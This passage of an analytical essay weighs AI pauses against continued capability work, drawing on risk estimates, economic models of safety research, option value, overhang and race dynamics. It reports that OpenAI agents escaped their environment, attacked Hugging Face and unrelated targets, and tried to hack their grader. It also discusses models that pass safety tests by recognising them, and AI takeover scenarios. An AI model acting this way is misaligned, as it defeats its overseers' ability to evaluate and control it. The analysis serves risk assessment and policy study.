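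Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked at AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the newest systems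 well, but journalists are more likely to report a frightening estimate than a reassuring one.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent for the risk of an irreversible AI takeover needs particular care, because other work builds on it. The project introduces it "for the sake of example", as what imaginary risk assessors might conclude about a takeoff at full speed. Takeoff here means the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outdoing top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure is a judgement that no measurement has confirmed. Takeover is also hard to define. The project suggests that it might count as takeover when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only when more than a billion people are dead.

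We can't average these numbers, since they come from different questions about different outcomes. But they do show that someone who now puts the risk at 5 percent could easily come to put it at 25 percent after talking to a different group of well-informed people. A capability advance that is good if the risk is 5 percent but bad if it is 25 percent is therefore not robustly positive.

### Thorstad's doubts about rapid self-improvement

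A takeoff lasting 18 months is possible only if AI greatly speeds up AI research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives some of the best reasons to doubt that this speedup will go very far. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve itself so quickly that it soon became orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

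That would take growth that keeps speeding up. In one model from Bostrom's 2014 book, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares this to a 1960 model that extended the trend in world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion.

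Thorstad thinks AI research will slow down too, partly because researchers find the easy ideas first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved steadily between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as it had at the start. Using AIs as researchers would not remove the problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find whoever did the research.

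One slow step can also hold up the whole process. If AI could do nine tenths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. In general, making a share *p* of the work instant multiplies speed by 1/(1 − *p*). Building factories and power stations takes time, and physics limits how small transistors can get. Thorstad adds that in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

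Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR gave this as the main reason Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Amodei gives the same explanation for AI's faster progress since about the summer.

This doesn't refute Thorstad, who grants that early growth can be fast, and it may illustrate the point about slow steps. By June, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. If the same share of all research work had become instant, research would have gone five times as fast, but METR estimates only a doubling. Other parts of the work, such as running experiments, probably sped up much less.

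Even so, Thorstad's argument allows for the tenfold speed-up in the example above, which would fit ten years of progress into one. He gives good reasons to expect a longer and more gradual takeoff than the AI Futures Project's example, and that would give people more chances to notice problems and fix them. His argument is strongest against the prospect of a machine thousands of times more intelligent than a person. It is much less reassuring about the first few steps beyond human ability, and many copies of a system somewhat better than the best humans might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

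### What current systems have done

How today's AI systems behave also affects estimates of the risk. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new frontier models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to break into the system that graded their performance.

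The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

The incident is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce systems that pursue success in ways their developers would forbid. It is less clearly evidence that AI will try to seize power. Trying to break into the grading system looks like an attempt to get a good score, but the attacks on unrelated targets are harder to explain that way. Amodei also says that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Even an AI that pursued only good scores could be dangerous because, as MIRI argues, more control helps with almost any goal.

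Safety tests can mislead people if a model recognises them and behaves well only during them, as Haggstrom warned. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, that a model with such aims fails a test half the time, and that a safe model always passes. A pass then lowers the chance of hidden aims from 20 to 11 percent. Now suppose that the dangerous model recognises 90 percent of tests, behaves well in all of those, and fails half of the rest. It then passes 95 percent of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of hidden aims only from 20 to 19.2 percent, which makes the test almost worthless.

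The second case is a worst case, because a model can identify a situation as a likely test without changing its behaviour, just as most drivers who notice a police car were already obeying the law.

Bad behaviour in tests is easier to interpret than good behaviour. If a model deceives its users in a test, we learn that current methods sometimes fail. Good behaviour shows only that the model behaves well in similar situations at its present level of ability. We can't infer from either result how a superintelligence would behave, because it would have options that no current model has, perhaps including defeating its overseers. Today's results can therefore make a high estimate of the risk more or less plausible, but they can't confirm it or rule it out.

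### What researchers could do with more time

Amodei's case for pacing depends on his claim that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, while today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety researchers.

This argument is a problem for people who oppose all capability work. If safety research was unproductive in 2023 and is productive now, the advances in between did some good by making it possible. The argument is also a problem for Amodei, because someone in 2029 could say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to be worth studying and that the time to slow down had only just come. He can answer this only if current models already show the important failures on a small scale. The Hugging Face incident is probably his best evidence that they do.

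MIRI's researchers think the hard part of the problem is still untouched, because methods that work on weaker models might fail on a system that could overpower its operators. On this view, researchers could spend several extra years removing deception and flattery from chatbots and be hardly any closer to a safe superintelligence.

The value of extra time may depend on when it comes. The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown is most valuable late in the takeoff, partly because more capable AI systems could then help with alignment research. If MIRI is right, though, those systems could by then mislead the people relying on them.

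The benefit of extra time also depends on which research people do with it. The project warns that a cap on assessed risk would reward companies for keeping near-term risk low but might not give them enough reason to do long-run safety research. If so, extra time would lead to many fixes for known failures but much less progress on the failures that MIRI fears.

### Gan's model of safety productivity

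Gan, an economist, builds a model in which the value of extra time depends on one unknown quantity, safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The model covers the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff. During that time, a regulator tries to keep the danger in any month below a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI progress by more than 12 months. The limit on delay matters because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

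Gan measures danger with a hazard rate, the rate at which catastrophe strikes at a given moment if it hasn't struck already:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of each step forward × speed) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The basic question is whether researchers can build up enough knowledge in time:

1. With no safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. If that lasted for a month, the chance of catastrophe would be 94 percent.
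2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or a chance of about 5 percent.
3. The unprotected hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
4. If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes about 17 months.
5. The regulator has 30 months available, 18 for the takeoff at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

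The 17 months of safety research fit easily into 30 only if Gan's estimate of research productivity is right. If the research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it will take more than 30 months, and no rule can satisfy both promises. Even at 57 percent, the companies would have to spend all 30 months entirely on safety, leaving no computing power to build the final model.

Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice. Companies put all their computing power into safety research for the first year, then follow the same 18-month path they would have taken at full speed. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, they have four times as much after that year, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed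 value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan can neither find a policy that works nor prove that none exists.

At the full assumed productivity, the slower policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 69 percent productivity, the slower policy leaves an 8 percent chance. Under the slower policy, customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

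In the model, slowing down can also increase the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, reserving most computing power for customers and safety research would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Keeping recent models out of AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its time late in the takeoff, when AI models are most dangerous.

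The model can also represent the disagreement between Amodei and MIRI about whether lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. If they carry over fully, a 12-month safety pause at the start of the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half the knowledge has lost its value by the end, the same pause cuts it to about 31 percent. If safety research also triples in productivity as AI systems improve, the best time for the pause is about nine months into the takeoff, which cuts the chance to 27 percent. Someone who shares MIRI's view would expect far more than half the knowledge to be lost.

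### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example and says they are judgements, not estimates. These inputs are the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies, the year of permitted delay, and the project's guess that strict limits on risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent.

Gan derives safety productivity from that last guess. The paper treats the strict limits as a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual level, and calculates how fast the research must work to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40. Each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The model assumes that safety research works fairly well, so it can't be used to test whether that is true. It can show how much follows from the assumption, and how quickly the regulator's promises fail if the assumption is too optimistic.

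Other inputs are illustrative choices. Gan assumes, for example, that putting 20 times as much computing power into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, and that half the danger comes from running models and the other half from steps forward. In Gan's model, research speed rises 28-fold during the takeoff, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Thorstad would surely dispute that speedup. Gan also tries a 36-month takeoff, and all but one of the main comparisons still have the same direction.

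The 75 percent estimate of the risk at full speed matters less than it may seem. The table applies Gan's 12-month pause, with safety research at its usual level, to lower estimates.

| Risk at full speed | After the pause, at the assumed productivity | At half that productivity | If safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 25% | 10% | 16% | 25% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 10.2% |
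| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 5.1% |

In every row, the pause removes a large part of the risk if safety research works even half as well as Gan assumes, and none of it if the research achieves nothing. Disagreement about how well safety research works can matter as much as disagreement about the size of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent and safety research works well has more to gain from a pause than someone who thinks the risk is 75 percent and the research is useless.

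Even people who care only about those now alive might accept the pause. About 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, so even if superintelligence would prevent every death from its first day, a one-year pause is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points. At a starting risk of 5 percent, safety research would have to remove a little under 2 percent of the remaining risk each month, which would make it about a fifth as productive as Gan assumes.

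## Which course keeps more options open

A pause can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, because people may learn in the meantime whether superintelligence is worth building. They can't undo a launch that kills everyone, but if they wait, they can usually still launch later. Economists call the added value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Suppose that building superintelligence now has a 70 percent chance of producing a good worth 100 and otherwise leaves people with nothing. Building now is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70. Suppose also that life without superintelligence is worth 20. People who wait until they know which case holds will build in the good case and keep the 20 in the bad one. If the delay uses up a share c of the good, waiting is worth:

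0.7 × 100 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × 20 = 76 − 70c

This is more than 70 as long as the delay reduces the good by less than about 8.6 percent. If people learn nothing by waiting, they end up worse off, because they face the same gamble later for a smaller prize.

How much people could accept losing to a delay depends heavily on how good life without superintelligence would be. If that life were worth 60, they could accept a delay that lost up to 26 percent of the good, but only 0.4 percent if it were worth 1.

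For waiting to be worthwhile, what people learn must also be able to change their decision. Suppose a safety test is right 80 percent of the time. After a bad result, the chance of the good outcome would still be 37 percent, so building would be worth 37 and the fallback only 20. People would build regardless of the result, so waiting for it would be pointless. In this example, a test has to be right more than 90 percent of the time to be useful.

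Waiting has option value here only because a launch is irreversible. If people could shut down a failed superintelligence and return to life as before, which is worth 20, they could build it at once and see what happened. Building immediately would then be worth 76.

### Learning by waiting and learning by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which people learn how dangerous a new technology is simply by waiting. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster but may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. Some of the sectors using it when the disaster happens will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists. The best policy in the model is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others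 as confidence grows.

In their main example, the flaw has a 20 percent chance of existing and takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it, and the damage would be one to five times what they produce. The chance of a flaw falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3 percent after 40. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years.

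If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The safest sectors would switch after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous would wait longer, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. They would also wait because the benefits would grow almost as fast as the 4 percent a year at which people discount the future, so most of the value lies far ahead and a delay loses little of it. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the technology is worth would instead switch sooner.

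The model is about when to use a technology, and it assumes the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. It therefore supports caution about deploying AI more directly than it supports slower research. It also assumes that people learn just as much if nobody uses the technology.

Gans (2024) challenges that last assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Some harms may show up only when many people use a system. For example, a social media algorithm may seem innocuous in the short term but change behaviour more broadly once it is deployed. In Gans's two-period model, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover a harm before the second.

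Suppose that each period of using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 and, if the system is harmful, also does damage of 2. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 50 percent. But if a first period of full use reveals the truth and they can then withdraw the system, they should try it at anything up to a 67 percent chance of harm, counting both periods equally, because the chance of a safe benefit in the second period can make up for a probable loss in the first.

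If they can't withdraw the system, the chance to learn leads optimists to adopt less at first and some pessimists to adopt more. At a 40 percent chance of harm, the best policy is to adopt the system in three quarters of its possible uses instead of all of them. At 52 percent, the best policy is to adopt it in a little under half instead of none. The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn changes the best rate of early adoption.

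| | People learn through use | People learn in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| They can reverse adoption | Faster | No change |
| They can't reverse adoption | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people survive and can respond to. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Gans's argument can still apply to weaker systems, since people learned a great deal when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. It supports advancing AI capabilities as long as the next failure is likely to be one that people can survive and learn from.

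Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either cares too little about harm to others or captures too much of the gain. The regulator does best with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the regulator can let the company choose its own pace, because a company biased towards risk slows down only when the evidence is bad enough that everyone else would want it to.

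"Best" here means that the policy has the strongest worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however biased it is. This is a narrower kind of robustness than being good under different moral views. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, under their assumptions, the regulator could later want to abandon any other policy with this guarantee. They leave open where the cap should be, which is most of what people disagree about.

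Some people consider the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal and did no significant harm. This is some evidence for learning by doing. But if the serious danger begins only at a higher level of capability, safe progress up to 2026 is little evidence that the next step will be safe.

### Options that more capable AI creates

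More capable AI can also give people choices they don't have now. Better models could help researchers test alignment methods, repair insecure software or design vaccines in time to stop an outbreak. Bostrom says an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons. A civilisation that refuses to build such tools may have fewer ways to respond when something else goes wrong.

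In the example, people may also lose both the fallback of 20 and the chance of the 100 if it takes many years to learn whether superintelligence is safe. Even if the delay does no other harm, waiting more than about 82 years is worse than building now if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. At 0.5 percent a year, the limit is about 16 years. For people alive today, it is about 10 years at the current death rate, since those who die during the wait have no options left.

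Not every advance keeps options open, though. People can use an AI model for vaccine development and still decide against going further, but an advance that also automates AI research may leave them unable to make that choice. The argument from new options is strongest for advances that developers can stop after, and for people who expect the background hazard to rise soon.

### When a ban doesn't end

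If humanity never built advanced AI, it might live on Earth much as it does now for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano ended it. On the impersonal view, that could be almost as great a loss as extinction this century, because nearly all the lives that could have existed never would. In that case, a permanent ban on advanced AI would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Suppose a pause would cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 to 10 percent but might become a permanent ban, which would be worth almost nothing compared with superintelligence going well. The pause would still improve humanity's prospects if the chance of permanence were below about 11 percent, since 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8, the chance of a good outcome without a pause.

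Temporary bans tend to last. The 2023 post *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out that the coalition that won a ban usually still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. In a more encouraging example from the post, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt in 1974 to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year, and research resumed.

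A ban that lasts for decades is still very different from a permanent one. On Bostrom's estimates, a century's delay would take away a tiny part of humanity's future, though almost everyone alive today would die before it ended. Extinction is also irreversible, while a later generation could repeal a ban unless the government enforcing it were too powerful to remove.

### Overhang

Other critics fear what happens when a pause does end. Chip makers may keep improving their products while a government forbids larger training runs. If the computing power that companies can afford doubles every year, then after a three-year pause they could train a model with eight times as much computing power as before. AI would jump ahead, and researchers and the public would not have had time to get used to the stages in between. Bostrom warns that, in an extreme case, a ban might last until people could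 run dangerous models on home computers, when no government could control them.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a jump. First, the limit has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, companies have to be able to catch up to where they would have been, instead of resuming at their old pace. Full catch-up is unlikely, because AI progress depends on earlier progress. Companies learn from each training run how to do the next, and better models bring in money, attract researchers and speed up research. A government could also avoid a sudden release by raising the limit in steps.

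History offers little support for the fear. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports that a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend. Optical cables also show a pause followed by rapid catch-up, but technical difficulties caused that pause, not a ban or a war.

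The post suggests that bans drive away investors and skilled workers, and that chip makers would improve their products more slowly without AI companies as customers. Both explanations apply less to the pauses people now propose. Under the AI Futures Project's version, companies would keep selling their existing models, so they would still have income and buy chips. They could also stockpile training data. An AI overhang could therefore be larger than the historical record suggests, especially if the rules limited training runs but not research into better algorithms.

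A pause can still be useful even with a large overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that the faster progress after a pause is a second-order effect, and that we shouldn't presume it outweighs the delay itself. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level in three years without a pause, or one year after the end of a three-year pause. The pause delays that level by a year, but safety researchers get three years with today's models and one with stronger ones, instead of three with stronger ones. This helps them only if a year with today's models is more than two thirds as useful as a year with stronger ones. Bostrom, who expects most safety progress to come once AGI exists, would probably put that fraction lower.

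An overhang does harm only if the ban ends or fails, so a critic who gives that danger full weight can't also give full weight to the danger of a permanent ban.

### Ways a pause can backfire

Besides overhang and permanence, Bostrom lists other ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, several of which concern timing and credibility. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If campaigners demand a pause, fail to get it, and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore their next warning.

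Others concern the rules themselves. Companies might put their effort into paperwork that doesn't improve safety. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where it would focus more on weapons and get less public oversight. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, and that people who expected less from the future would fight harder over what they had. Agitation for a pause could turn some people violent, or provoke AI companies to unite against critics and push safety researchers aside.

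How likely these failures are depends on who does the pausing.

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Bostrom's main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer slows down alone | A competitor catches up | Too short, since leads are now a matter of months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Bureaucracy, militarisation, leaders using AI to seize power, lasting too long |
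| Countries agree on a ban | The countries agree to end it, or some cheat | Permanence and oppressive enforcement if it is strict, secret projects if it is lax |

Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This would reduce the risk of the pause becoming permanent.

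The list shows that a pause is not automatically the cautious choice, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on it. Many of these items can also happen without a pause. Armies are interested in AI anyway, and leaders could use more capable systems to seize power. Bostrom acknowledges that a failed campaign can also do good, for example by making governments more willing to fund safety research.

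### Preparing to act without slowing down

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose keeping options open without a pause. They think AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, but that nobody knows what its risks and benefits will be. Governments will have to regulate it at some point, and it takes years to build the institutions to do that well. So governments should avoid heavy regulation now and start preparing immediately:

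- require AI companies to report on their models and safety measures, and have auditors check the reports
- protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers
- test the strongest models, and hire enough experts to understand the results
- help companies protect their models from foreign spies
- write rules that officials can update quickly.

They illustrate the last point with a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model had apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. If the bill had become law, lawmakers would have needed another bill to correct the threshold.

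Winter and Bullock say these measures would have a "negligible impact on innovation" and cost mainly public money. Given what is at stake, they would spend almost without limit and accept even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money. The main objection is that officials with more power to regulate may use it too soon or abuse it, so Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list.

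The plan works only if a warning comes in time. In the opening example, suppose people go ahead at once, and if superintelligence is going to turn out badly, the government has a chance w of noticing and stopping it early enough to save the 20. Going ahead is then worth 70 + 6w. That is 76 if a timely warning is certain, which beats any delay that loses some of the good, and 70 if a warning never comes, the same as going ahead unprepared. At a 50 percent chance of a warning, a pause that settled the question would be better if it lost less than about 4.3 percent of the good.

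There have already been some warnings, including the attack on Hugging Face. But a model that recognises safety tests could pass them all, and progress could be too fast for ordinary reporting. Winter and Bullock speak well of an abandoned federal rule under which about five companies would have emailed the government every few months. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, so such a rule might produce only one report during those three months.

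A warning also has to lead to action. With the measures on the list, a government would learn a lot about a dangerous model but gain little new power to stop it. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect automatically when a model shows a specified ability, which could save months if legislators passed them beforehand. For such rules to work without a clear warning, an early sign of danger would have to trigger them, and companies would sometimes have to stop for a false alarm. That would slow progress somewhat, which the plan is meant to avoid.

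Winter and Bullock's own assumptions also give a reason to slow down. If governments need five years to prepare and dangerous AI is three years away, they will be ready two years late unless AI development slows. Winter and Bullock concede that preparation may at some point stop being enough. They oppose restrictions now partly because they doubt that restrictions would reduce the danger while authoritarian states kept developing AI, and partly because they see no realistic chance of sweeping restrictions becoming law soon.

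Still, the preparations come close to being robustly positive. They are useful whether alignment is easy or hard, and they don't delay anyone's medical treatment. A pause would require inspectors and secure data centres as much as light regulation would.

### Is a pause more robust than an advance?

The table applies the opening example to different kinds of pause to show when waiting is safer than building. Each pause in the table loses 3 percent of the good, and a permanent ban leaves people with the 20.

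| Chance that building turns out well | Build now | Pause that settles the question | Pause that teaches nothing | Pause that settles it but has a 10% chance of becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 66.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| 70% | 70 | 73.9 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 82.4 |

None of the pauses in the table does better than building in every row, so a pause isn't robustly positive either. Someone who favours a pause at 70 percent would have to change their mind if they concluded that they would learn nothing by waiting, or that the pause had a one in ten chance of never ending. Informed people could easily believe either of these.

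However, a pause that reliably ends loses at most 2.7 points compared with building now, and it can gain more than 6. A pause that may never end can lose almost 8. The case for a pause as the safer mistake therefore depends on how it ends. A fixed end date or a limit that rises in steps would make that case much stronger, and a plan for what researchers will find out in the meantime would also help.

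## What one actor's restraint changes when rivals continue

An advance in AI can change how soon superintelligence arrives, who builds it first, and how hard everyone else then races. AI developers often defend their work by arguing that a pause would achieve little because someone else would do the same work anyway. They are usually at least partly right, but their argument mainly addresses how soon superintelligence arrives.

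Even a small change in timing can matter. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 20 percent and falls by two percentage points with each year of delay. An advance that brings superintelligence forward by one week then raises the risk by about 0.04 points, or about 3.2 million expected deaths in a world of 8.2 billion people. If the earlier launch goes well, it saves the roughly 1.2 million people who would otherwise have died that week, so the expected number of lives saved is about 950,000. On balance the advance does harm, though it would do good if the risk fell by less than about 0.6 points a year.

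Now suppose a second team would have made the same discovery slightly later, so the first team brought superintelligence forward by only a tenth of a week. Its work then causes about 320,000 expected deaths and saves about 95,000 expected lives. The harm and the benefit have shrunk by the same proportion, so the advance is still harmful on balance. A developer who discounts the harm because somebody else would have caused it must also discount the benefit of earlier cures.

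The other two effects can easily be larger than the first. Suppose a careful developer would run a 10 percent risk and a careless one 30 percent, and each is equally likely to be first.

| What the advance changes | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives a week sooner | +0.04 points |
| The careful developer becomes one percentage point more likely to be first | −0.20 points |
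| Rivals invest more in response, which brings superintelligence forward by another month | +0.17 points |

Together these effects almost exactly cancel. The advance is not robustly positive, because a slightly different guess about any of them would change whether it seems to do good or harm.

### Why companies race when they would rather slow down

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if the others do.

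*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though all of them assign achieving AGI a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

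Suppose there are three companies, the winner gains 100, and there is a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each of them loses 100. Even a company that was certain to win would expect to lose 20, so all three would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a company that drops out while the others continue expects to lose 60. If it stays in, it expects to lose only about 47, because it has a one in three chance of the prize if there is no catastrophe. Dropping out makes sense for the company only if its departure would cut the chance of catastrophe to below about 47 percent.

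Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an earlier model of how a race affects safety. Each team has a capability, which is a matter of luck and skill, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works without disaster. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses this level:

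safety = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

- μ is how widely capability varies between teams, compared with the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.
- e is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- n is the number of teams.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, using this formula and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams.

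| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Full restraint is possible when there are few teams, they don't hate each other, and skill helps a team more than skipping precautions does. When teams know everyone's capability, how many precautions the leader takes depends on its lead over the second team. A leader with a narrow lead takes few, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by taking fewer.

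At full enmity, shown in the first column, one team's withdrawal lowers the risk from 80 to 75 percent if there were five teams, and from 50 percent to zero if there were two. The model does not include a team that would stay careful even if that meant losing the race, which is the kind of company Anthropic's defenders have in mind.

A leader's progress can also make the teams behind it more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. Only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's recklessness could ruin both.

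### How much one company can achieve alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what happens if one of three racing companies slows down. The model starts from the same 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk as Gan's model of safety productivity. A company that speeds up gets all the benefit of finishing sooner and a better chance of winning the market, but it counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two companies would bear the rest. Racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If they agreed on the pace that maximised their joint profits, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent.

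| Capability research at the company that slows down | Response of its two rivals | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of computing power (the jointly best pace) | Cut research from 50% to 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | Cut it to 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | Cut it to 46% | 68% | 52% |

One company's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what a common rule would. That is still a large reduction in risk, but most of it follows from an assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. Under that assumption, if one company almost stopped, the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals didn't respond. If the danger instead depended only on the world's most advanced system, a company that stopped while a rival was level with it could reduce the danger only by leading the rival to slow down.

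If one company slows down, its rivals might even speed up. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what each company would keep without it. With three companies, the prize has to be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful. They find that if a company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. An announcement that the company can easily reverse probably wouldn't count as such a commitment.

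By Gan's numbers, a company that moves another 1 percent of its computing power into capability research finishes about three days sooner and adds about 0.08 percentage points to the risk, or more than six million expected deaths. These results depend heavily on the 75 percent risk at full speed. If that risk were 25 percent, the same change would add about 0.05 points, and a common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent.

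Extra safety work doesn't remove the incentive to race. If all three companies raised their safety research from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The risk would fall to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if they also followed a common pace. For the same reason, Gan concludes that the White House accord won't slow the race.

If every company immediately published all its capability findings, companies would slow to the common pace. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be little reason to hurry. But foreign rivals could read the findings too, and a company that kept some of its research private would have a reason to speed up again.

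### When rivals can slow down together

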